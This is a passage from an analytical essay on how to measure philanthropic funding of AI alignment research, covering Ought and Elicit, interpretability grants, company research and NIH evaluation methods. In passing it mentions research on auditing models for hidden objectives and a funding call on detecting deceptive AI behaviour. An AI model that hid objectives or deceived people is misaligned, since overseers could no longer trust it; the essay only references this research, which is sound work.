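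Ought concluded that the method could identify some bad arguments but was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It hoped that larger arguments and better instructions would help. The results are therefore weak support for factored cognition, but they hardly refute it.

### Money after the experiments

Ought says these experiments ended at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, which Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced as a tool for making forecasts. The same post still listed factored cognition among "yet unproven approaches" and described automated forecasting as a place to test such ideas. By March 2022, Elicit had become a research assistant that began with literature reviews, according to Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022). Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022) confirms that Elicit was Ought's only project a month later.

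The grants continued throughout. The EA Forum also lists $5 million from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, more than Open Philanthropy had given in total. This brings the recorded total to $9.12 million, of which Ought received $7.49 million (82%) after 2019. A chart that coded Ought as factored cognition would show funding for the topic peaking in 2022, more than two years after the experiments stopped.

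Even the 2020 grant is poor evidence that the results had impressed anyone. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* attributes the amount to a committee's combined judgments and lists much the same pros and cons as before. Ought published its final results on 11 January 2020, the same month as the grant, so the committee had probably chosen the amount without them.

The last grant appears in two lists. Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) records $358,000 of general support, apparently the same award that the Survival and Flourishing Fund attributes to Tallinn. If so, adding the two lists would count it twice, as $716,000. The institute's description is more useful for coding the grant by topic because it mentions Elicit.

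The institute published that entry in July 2023. In September, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a separate public benefit corporation, and that most of its staff had moved there. Elicit had raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for several years, but might resume work if Elicit made money. A grant list can't show any of this, because the new money was investment and the old grants had partly turned into equity.

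Ought would dispute that its topic had changed, because in 2022 it described Elicit's architecture as an implementation of factored cognition. To determine whether a medical study was double-blind, for example, the software could split the question into smaller ones, down to whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo. A person could check each answer, which Ought thought was safer than training one large model to produce the final answer directly. Open Philanthropy also wrote on its 2018 grant page that it expected Ought to become more "application-driven" over time, so it knew a shift like this was possible.

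Both descriptions are reasonable, depending on how the agenda is defined. Ought had stopped testing whether splitting up hard questions works and begun building a product that relied on doing so. If the agenda means the experiments, it ended in 2019, and only the $525,000 from 2018 came early enough to pay for most of them. That is 13% of the money in the table (525,000 ÷ 4,118,333). If the agenda means any work that uses the idea, it lasted until 2023 and all the money counts.

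In August 2022, someone asked Ought whether anyone else was still researching factored cognition. Ought was unsure at first, then named people interested in it at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. Grant lists don't include the research budgets of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and this omission leaves a far larger gap in the data on interpretability.

### Grants for interpretability

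Open Philanthropy's first large open call in this area dates from 28 October 2021, according to Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021). The call covered deep learning projects in four areas: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest. Applicants could normally request up to $1 million for up to two years. According to an editors' note, the interpretability section was written by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, so a company researcher helped decide what the philanthropic money would fund.

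The resulting grants share one row, which gives a total but no amount for each recipient. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally gave a total of $14,459,002 and named 24 recipients, six of them apparently funded for interpretability. A later version, updated in March 2024, gives a total of $15,700,072 and names 23 recipients, five of them for interpretability. It added three academics and removed four people without a listed institution. The removals are consistent with Open Philanthropy's 2023 decision to take some individuals' names off its pages, so they don't mean that those people lost their grants.

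An equal split among the 23 names would assign interpretability $3.4 million (15.70 × 5 ÷ 23). If all seven people listed under interpretability in either version received the normal maximum, its share would be $7 million, or 45% of the row's total. Its share could also be far lower, because the other recipients' maximums add up to more than that total.

Later grants are easier to code. One of the seven was David Bau, who studies the internal workings of language models at Northeastern University. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the university $562,128 over two years for his research, and in 2024 it gave nearly double that, $1,095,017, for another two years. Another $116,072 paid for Sam Marks's postdoctoral position in Bau's lab. Open Philanthropy also gave Harvard $1,000,000 over two years for work led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who planned to study whether language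 models form internal models of their users and of themselves.

These four grants total $2.77 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's interpretability grants from January 2022 to April 2024 ($1.43 million + $1.88 million) bring the total to $6.1 million, and the most that the 2021 call could have paid under its normal limit would bring it to $13.1 million. Grants to groups such as Timaeus and FAR AI would raise it more, but the total still covers more than two years of work at many institutions.

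Bau's lab also shows why philanthropic lists can understate even academic funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project led by Bau that gives researchers a cheaper way to examine the largest models. The grant supports the same agenda and some of the same people, but readers would have to search a government database to find it.

### Research at AI companies

Companies published much of the best-known interpretability research of this period. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported finding millions of interpretable features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. That July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to plan rhymes and add numbers. None of these projects appears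 in a funder's list of grants, because the companies paid for them.

AI companies rarely publish the size of their interpretability teams, so author lists are a rough substitute. The 2025 Anthropic paper has more than 25 authors. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, including computing, 25 authors would cost $12.5 million a year, though they may have spent only part of a year on the paper. Even so, one company team may well cost as much in a year as the highest multi-year grant total above.

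Philanthropy had a part in this research that is hard to see in the lists. Adam Jermyn and Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper, had earlier received small grants from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund to work independently. Marks also moved to Anthropic, where he led a 2025 study on auditing a model for hidden objectives. Three recipients from the 2021 call, Roger Grosse, Samuel Bowman and Monte MacDiarmid, moved there too, at least part-time. The grants may have helped these people enter or stay in the field, but they might have joined a company anyway.

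Work also moves from companies back to nonprofits. Anthropic released tools in 2025 for tracing a model's steps, and Decode Research, a small nonprofit, hosts an interface to them on its website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $133,000 for Decode Research in 2024. Comparing that grant with everything people later did on the site would credit the fund with work that Anthropic largely paid for.

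Changes in research direction inside companies do not appear in grant lists either. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give them lower priority. That December the team, led by Neel Nanda, argued for choosing problems where researchers could measure progress on real models, instead of trying to explain a whole network. Because a few company teams do so much of the field's work, this change in direction may matter more than a change in any one funder's grants.

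Funders may be moving in a similar direction. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a Schmidt Sciences pilot programme that offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for work on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. Proposals were due in May 2026 and projects last one to three years, so most of the research will probably appear from 2027 onwards.

### From award to publication

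After a funder awards and pays a grant, the recipient hires or keeps staff, who do the research and then publish it. Delays can arise at every step, and a request for proposals adds another step before the award.

| Example | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's deep learning call | Call, October 2021 | Awards, April 2022 | 6 months |
| Ought, early work | First grant, May 2018 | Progress report, December 2018 | 7 months |
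| Ought, last experiment | First grant, May 2018 | Results, January 2020 | 20 months |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Individual grant, October 2022 | Paper on sparse autoencoders, September 2023 | 11 months |

Hiring accounts for part of Ought's delay. The 2018 grant was meant to help it hire up to four people by 2020. Ought hired a research engineer before the end of 2018, and a machine-learning engineer and a chief operating officer by October 2019. Cunningham could start sooner because his grant paid for his time.

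Judging from these examples, substantial results take roughly 11 to 20 months from the award, or 17 to 26 months from the start of a call. These estimates come from very few cases and leave out projects that never published. A new university group may well take longer, since students and postdocs often start on fixed dates. A two-year grant also keeps producing papers long after the first.

For comparing topics, papers from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a better match for 2022 awards than papers from 2022. The choice of years matters most when an agenda is changing quickly. Interpretability papers from 2022 mostly reflect earlier decisions, so comparing them with funding from the 2021 call would make that call look unproductive.

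Research can also come before funding. Cunningham's paper on sparse autoencoders came out a month before the method first appeared in the purpose lines of his and Logan Smith's grants. Bau received a second grant seven months after the first, long before a two-year project could have finished. In cases like these, funders may be responding to existing research, so if an agenda's papers and grants increase together, the papers may have led to the grants.

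Grantees from the 2021 call had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. These reports would allow much better estimates of the delays, but Open Philanthropy doesn't routinely publish them.

### Linking a grant to its output

Researchers often name their funders in an acknowledgement at the end of a paper. This is the most direct link between a grant and a paper, and a reader can search for it automatically. But the search has to include every name a funder has used, such as Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, and sometimes the name of the receiving charity. It also finds little from groups that, like Ought, published mostly on their own websites. When an acknowledgement lists three funders, it rarely shows how much each one paid, and counting the paper once for each funder triples the measured output.

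Grantees' own publication lists include reports, software and blog posts that a search of academic papers would miss. But they also include work that began before the grant or that someone else funded. Bau's list, for example, would mix research supported by Open Philanthropy with research supported by the National Science Foundation. The lists can also omit unpublished work, a problem Sempere encountered when checking on Long-Term Future Fund grantees.

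A third method is to count staff by agenda each year, using team pages, author lists and job titles. Unlike methods based on grants, this can cover companies and nonprofits in the same way. However, a headcount doesn't show who funded the work or what it achieved, and part-time work is easy to miscount. Coding work by agenda also remains a problem. For example, Ought had 10 people in August 2022, and either none or nearly all of them worked on factored cognition, depending on whether building Elicit counts.

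For small grants, searching for papers by the grantee is often better than searching for papers that acknowledge the grant. Acknowledgements would link Marks's postdoctoral grant to papers from Northeastern, but probably not to his work after he moved to Anthropic. A reader who searched for papers under his name would also find that later work, and could report it separately as research by a former grantee without claiming that a grant of $116,072 paid for a company's study.

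None of these methods can establish that a grant caused the research. That would require knowing what similar people did without funding, and philanthropic grant lists don't include rejected applicants.

### Why papers per dollar misleads

Once someone has linked papers to grants, dividing one by the other is tempting. The result depends heavily on what each kind of research costs:

papers per dollar = papers per researcher per year ÷ (staff cost + computing cost per researcher per year)

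Suppose a researcher in agent foundations and one in interpretability are each paid $150,000 a year and write two papers a year. The first needs almost no computing, while the second needs another $150,000 of it each year. A $600,000 grant pays for four years of work and eight papers in agent foundations, but two years and four papers in interpretability. Agent foundations looks twice as productive, although both researchers write papers at the same rate.

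Free resources distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind used more than a fifth as much computing to produce its Gemma Scope autoencoders as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. An academic who uses those autoencoders can write a paper with a small grant, and the funder's papers per dollar will look excellent because Google paid for the expensive part. If a company later stopped releasing such tools, the same funder would seem less effective even if its grants hadn't changed.

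Paper counts also measure output unevenly. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in its final experiment and produced one online report, which an index of academic papers might not include. In August 2022, Ought said that about 10,000 people a month were using Elicit, but a paper count would not reflect that use.

Comparisons of funding and output are safer between groups that work on the same agenda and pay for similar amounts of computing. Even then, grant money plus the market price of donated computing is a fairer figure than grant money alone. To compare groups across agendas, a reader can report staff, computing and output separately, then ask people who know each field whether the results were worth the cost.

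## A comparison with fuller records: the US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency. Economists have been able to compare people who won NIH grants with similar applicants who didn't. NIH's grant records also describe each project's subject and link projects to papers. Wallach (2011) puts NIH's awards at about 80,000 a year in *Statistical Topic Models for Science and Innovation Policy*. That is more than 400 times the 184 AI grants that Coefficient Giving lists for 2025.

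### The public database

RePORTER, NIH's public database, gives a project's title and abstract and links it to publications, patents and clinical trials, according to Cebotari and Praskievicz (2024) in *NIH's Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization (RCDC) System*. *Scientific evidence based rare disease research discovery with research funding data* counts 2,457,303 funding records and 2,555,300 publications in NIH's public download for 1985 to 2019.

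A project that NIH funds for several years can have a separate record for each year, so a five-year project can add to five years' totals. The download contained 2,457,303 records but only 654,347 distinct titles, or about 3.8 records per title. Open Philanthropy's list, by contrast, put all five years of CHAI's money in the year of the award.

NIH's trends are also less noisy because it makes so many awards. If a topic receives 800 awards a year and the standard deviation of award size equals the mean, the formula used earlier for Open Philanthropy implies that the topic's yearly total would vary by about 5% by chance (√((1 + 1²) ÷ 800)), compared with about 60% for Open Philanthropy's AI grants as a whole.

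RePORTER lists only awards, however. Economists who studied NIH's rejected applicants needed its internal records.

### How NIH assigns topics

From 1972, NIH indexed its awards by hand with terms from a thesaurus. For fiscal year 2008 it switched to software, and NIH's *Categorization Process* explains the steps. Experts define a category, such as diabetes, as a list of terms. They give the more important terms greater weight and set a threshold for how closely a project must match the list. The software searches each project's title, abstract, aims and statement of public health relevance, and scores the terms it finds by how often they occur. Terms in the title always score highest. Projects that reach the threshold go into the category.

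Experts tested each definition on every project in the database, then adjusted the terms, weights and threshold. They still review the lists of projects, but Cebotari and Praskievicz do not report an error rate.

The software counts a grant in full in every category it fits. NIH's example is a project on depression in older men with diabetes, which could fit under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million, it would add $4 million to the categories' combined total. A category's total is therefore like the maximum for a cause in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Other projects fit no category.

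Some categories measure something other than their names suggest. "Drug Abuse" covers all of the National Institute on Drug Abuse's spending and nothing else, so addiction research at other institutes doesn't count. If addiction projects moved into or out of that institute, the category's total would change even though the research hadn't.

NIH had 315 public categories in fiscal year 2022. It adds new ones, such as coronaviruses and artificial intelligence, in response to requests, so a research area can grow for some time before it has an official category.

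### The topic map

Edmund Talley, of NIH's neurology institute, and colleagues instead used a topic model in *Database of NIH grants using machine-learned categories and graphical clustering* (2011). The model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic, without anyone defining the topics in advance. It represents each grant as a mixture of topics, and the fraction of the grant's words that belong to a topic indicates how relevant the grant is to that topic. A second algorithm places grants with similar wording close together on a map.

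The map can split official categories that are too broad. In the team's slides, *Topic Modeling and Clustering NIH Grants*, two clusters hold about 56% of the awards in the "Sleep Research" category. In the same slides, microRNA (small molecules that regulate genes) is the topic that changed most between 2007 and 2009. The topics that appeared alongside it shifted from cell biology towards physiology and signs of cancer. A similar model of alignment grants might detect a method such as sparse autoencoders before anyone wrote a codebook entry for it.

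But many machine-made topics are poor. In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (2011), Mimno, Wallach and colleagues trained a model with 500 topics on 300,000 abstracts of NIH grants and related papers. Two experts from the neurology institute judged 148 topics in their own field and rated 90 good (61%), 21 intermediate and 37 bad (25%). One common flaw was that a topic combined unrelated subjects because they shared a word, such as "acids" in fatty acids and nucleic acids. The slides for the map give a much higher figure, 94.3% good, but it is unclear from them whether this is a share of the topics or of the text.

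Mimno and colleagues also devised an automatic check, which adds up a score for every pair of a topic's most probable words:

score for a pair = log((documents with both words + 1) ÷ documents with the higher-ranked word)

The top word in one bad topic was "aging", which occurred in 487 documents. Of these, 55 also contained "lifespan", so that pair scored −2.2 (the natural logarithm of 56 ÷ 487). None contained "globin", a blood protein, so that pair scored −6.2 (the logarithm of 1 ÷ 487). The experts had rated 15 of the 20 topics with the lowest total scores as bad, and 18 of the 20 with the highest as good.

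The smallest topics usually had the worst results, which is discouraging for anyone studying an agenda with as few grants as agent foundations. Alignment grant lists also contain much less text per grant than NIH's abstracts. NIH now keeps two separate sets of labels: its official categories, and the topics that an AI system assigns and experts check in an NIH analysis tool.

### Applicants near the funding line

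NIH reviewers score each application, and the institutes mostly fund the best scores until the money runs out. Applicants who just made the cutoff should be much like those who just missed it, so the grant is the most likely cause of any difference in their later output.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) used this comparison in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*. They studied applications from 1980 to 2000 for the R01, NIH's standard grant for a research project. Institutes sometimes fund applications out of order, so Jacob and Lefgren had to allow for applicants who won despite a score below the line or lost despite one above it. The basic calculation is:

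effect of a grant = gap in publications at the line ÷ gap in the chance of funding at the line

For example, if applicants just above the line published 0.6 more papers and were 60 percentage points more likely to get a grant, the estimated effect of a grant would be one extra paper (0.6 ÷ 0.6).

Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that similar researchers would have published about 14 papers without the grant (1 ÷ 0.07). The effect was probably small because unsuccessful applicants often found other money, so the study mostly compared researchers with NIH funding to researchers with different funding. If a grant leads to five additional papers for a researcher with no other funding, and four in five rejected applicants find equivalent support, the measured effect is one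 paper (5 × 0.2), even though the money pays for a lot of research.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study of early-career medical awards, found a similar pattern. Winners and comparable rejected applicants did not differ significantly in publications or citations, but winners later raised more research money. An award may therefore help someone's career without measurably increasing the number of papers they publish.

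Losing funding can do far more damage to a lab that has nothing to replace it. Tham (2020) studied labs whose NIH renewals were delayed. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by reducing payments to employees. Labs with other grants reduced these payments by less. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow staff in labs with a single R01. A funding gap of more than 30 days raised their chance of not working in the US by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a baseline of about 7.5%.

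These results are compatible with Jacob and Lefgren's, because a senior scientist may keep publishing at nearly the same rate while a junior colleague leaves research. In alignment, someone living on one stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund has more in common with the staff of a single-grant lab than with the average R01 applicant.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, estimates how extra NIH funding affects a whole research area. NIH panels score applications by scientific field, but applicants compete for money at the institute responsible for a disease. Equally good applications can therefore have different results depending on what else that institute has received. The paper uses these differences to find areas that got extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. The extra money led to more patents by drug and biotechnology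 companies, so public grants added to private research in biomedicine.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

NIH also issues requests for applications on chosen subjects, with money set aside for each. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much funding it takes to move scientists to a new topic.

Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, using software that scores documents as more similar when they share more terms, especially rare ones. He looked at which scientists applied and how much money each call offered. His model also accounted for the number of competitors a scientist would expect, because a large call is less attractive if many others apply.

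The main estimate is that a change of one standard deviation in similarity affects a scientist's choice as much as a fourfold change in expected funding (the amount on offer multiplied by the chance of winning it). Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier draft that put the difference at $1 million a year, which implies a rise from about $0.33 million to $1.33 million.

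One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be more similar to that work than average, while a DNA vaccine against the monkey counterpart of HIV would be about average in similarity. Myers estimates that the virologist would need four times the expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue trial.

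Money still had some effect on whether scientists applied, but similarity mattered much more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity affects whether scientists apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th. Myers also found that targeted calls may be worth their extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

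The way NIH chose subjects for its calls could bias the estimate. NIH staff told Myers that they often used calls to fill gaps where NIH had few active grants. If scientists had avoided a subject because it looked unpromising, its distance from their past work would not be the only reason for their reluctance.

Myers's results affect how to read Open Philanthropy's 2024 benchmark grants. If AI researchers behave at all like biomedical ones, many of the applicants were probably already close to the subject, and the call may have had more effect on who got funded than on what people worked on. The fourfold figure probably doesn't apply to alignment research, though. Biomedical labs often own single pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000, while a theorist can change topic without replacing any equipment. Many alignment researchers are also early in their careers and haven't built up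 as much specialised knowledge to abandon.

### The grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the US government cancelled many NIH grants because of their topics. The cancellations could show how much those topics depended on the money, if researchers can identify them. NIH assigns its official categories to grants once a year, so many of the cancelled grants had none.

Grant Witness, a project that tracks grant terminations, predicted the missing spending categories for recent grants with a model trained on more than 88,000 older grants. Ross (2026), in *Added NIH spending category predictions for recent grants*, reports a test on 10,000 other grants. The model wrongly added a category in 4.7% of cases and missed a correct one in 7.8%, with categories weighted by how common they are. For Alzheimer's disease, the rates were 1.8% and 1.9%.

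Even error rates that low can badly distort a small category. If 4% of 10,000 grants really concerned Alzheimer's disease, the model would find 392 of those 400 and wrongly add 173 others (1.8% × 9,600), so 31% of the grants it labelled as Alzheimer's research would be about something else (173 ÷ 565). A coder using a language model to look for a rare alignment agenda would have the same problem. The test also used older grants with known categories, and the model may do worse on cancelled grants if their subjects or wording are unusual.

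The disruption went well beyond the cancelled grants. Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos* reports that perhaps 2,600 federal grants, worth about $1.4 billion, were still unresolved in 2026. It also reports that NIH and the National Science Foundation were making three-quarters of their usual number of awards. NIH's calls for specific kinds of research fell from as many as 850 a year to 120 in 2025, and it issued only 14 by mid-March 2026.

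These figures measure lost funding and opportunities, not lost research. Tham's studies of delays suggest that spending and jobs would fall first and the number of papers later, because many papers already in progress had their funding. A study that compares cancelled topics with others will have to allow for the general cut, which reduced funding for both. The effect on research could easily be larger than the one Jacob and Lefgren found, since a researcher whose subject the government opposes can't simply apply to another federal agency.

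### Could anyone repeat these studies for alignment?

The number of applicants is the first obstacle. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs:

applicants per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². If the standard deviation of publications equals their mean, detecting an effect of 7% takes about 3,200 funded and 3,200 rejected applicants (15.7 ÷ 0.07²), while detecting an effect of 50% takes only 63 of each (15.7 ÷ 0.5²). A study of applicants near a funding line needs more, because most applicants are far from the line. The Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants are therefore too few to detect an effect as small as Jacob and Lefgren's, but might be enough to detect a large one. A large effect is plausible where a grant lets someone do research full-time instead of taking a different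 job.

The Long-Term Future Fund also came close to creating the right conditions for such a comparison. When it raised its standards at the end of 2022, it began rejecting applications of a quality it had recently funded. If the managers from that time shared their votes with a researcher, the researcher could compare applicants who received the same score before and after the change. A simultaneous drop in other funding for such projects would weaken the comparison, because applicants rejected in 2023 had fewer alternatives than those rejected a year earlier.

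The same method would be hard to use on the other two main funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm gives groups amounts that vary continuously, so no single score separates groups that get a full grant from groups that get nothing. At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker may reshape a proposal before approving it, so there may be no rejected version of the same project to compare it with. Jake Mendel, for example, turned a $10,000 request into a $1 million project.

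Even a good estimate of how general support affects a group's output wouldn't show which agenda the money supported. Rejected applicants may also join an AI company and continue the same work there. The measured effect of funding on the topic would then be small, as at NIH, even though philanthropic funders would have lost the researcher.

The table compares NIH's records with what alignment funders usually publish.

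| Record | At NIH | Alignment funders |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applications | Internal records, used in some studies | Unpublished; some totals from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Reviewers' scores | Internal records, used in some studies | Unpublished for individual reviewers |
| Description of the work | Public title and abstract | A few words, often "general support" |
| Money by year | Public | Usually one total |
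| Links to papers | Public | None |

Funders could fix the last three rows for future grants without revealing anything about rejected applicants. For each grant, they could publish an abstract and a yearly payment schedule, and assign a number for researchers to cite in their papers. Groups with general support could report each year the share of staff time they spent on each agenda. Grant numbers would also help readers trace which company papers cite philanthropically funded research, much as Azoulay and colleagues linked grants to patents.

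Rejected applications need more care, because the field is so small that a project's description can identify the applicant even without a name. Funders could instead give a few researchers confidential access to applications, scores, requested amounts and decisions. The researchers would also need to know what the applicants did next and who paid for it. Tham and colleagues had to combine NIH's grant list with university payment data and federal tax records to find this out, according to Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*. The university data came from 33 institutions, and many alignment grantees work at none of them. Surveying all applicants two years after the decision would be a cheaper substitute, though those who had left the field would probably be the least likely to reply.

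A funder unwilling to share applications could still publish the number of applications and awards for each research agenda in every round. These counts would help distinguish a change in what people proposed from a change in what the funder chose, though they wouldn't measure the effect of a grant.
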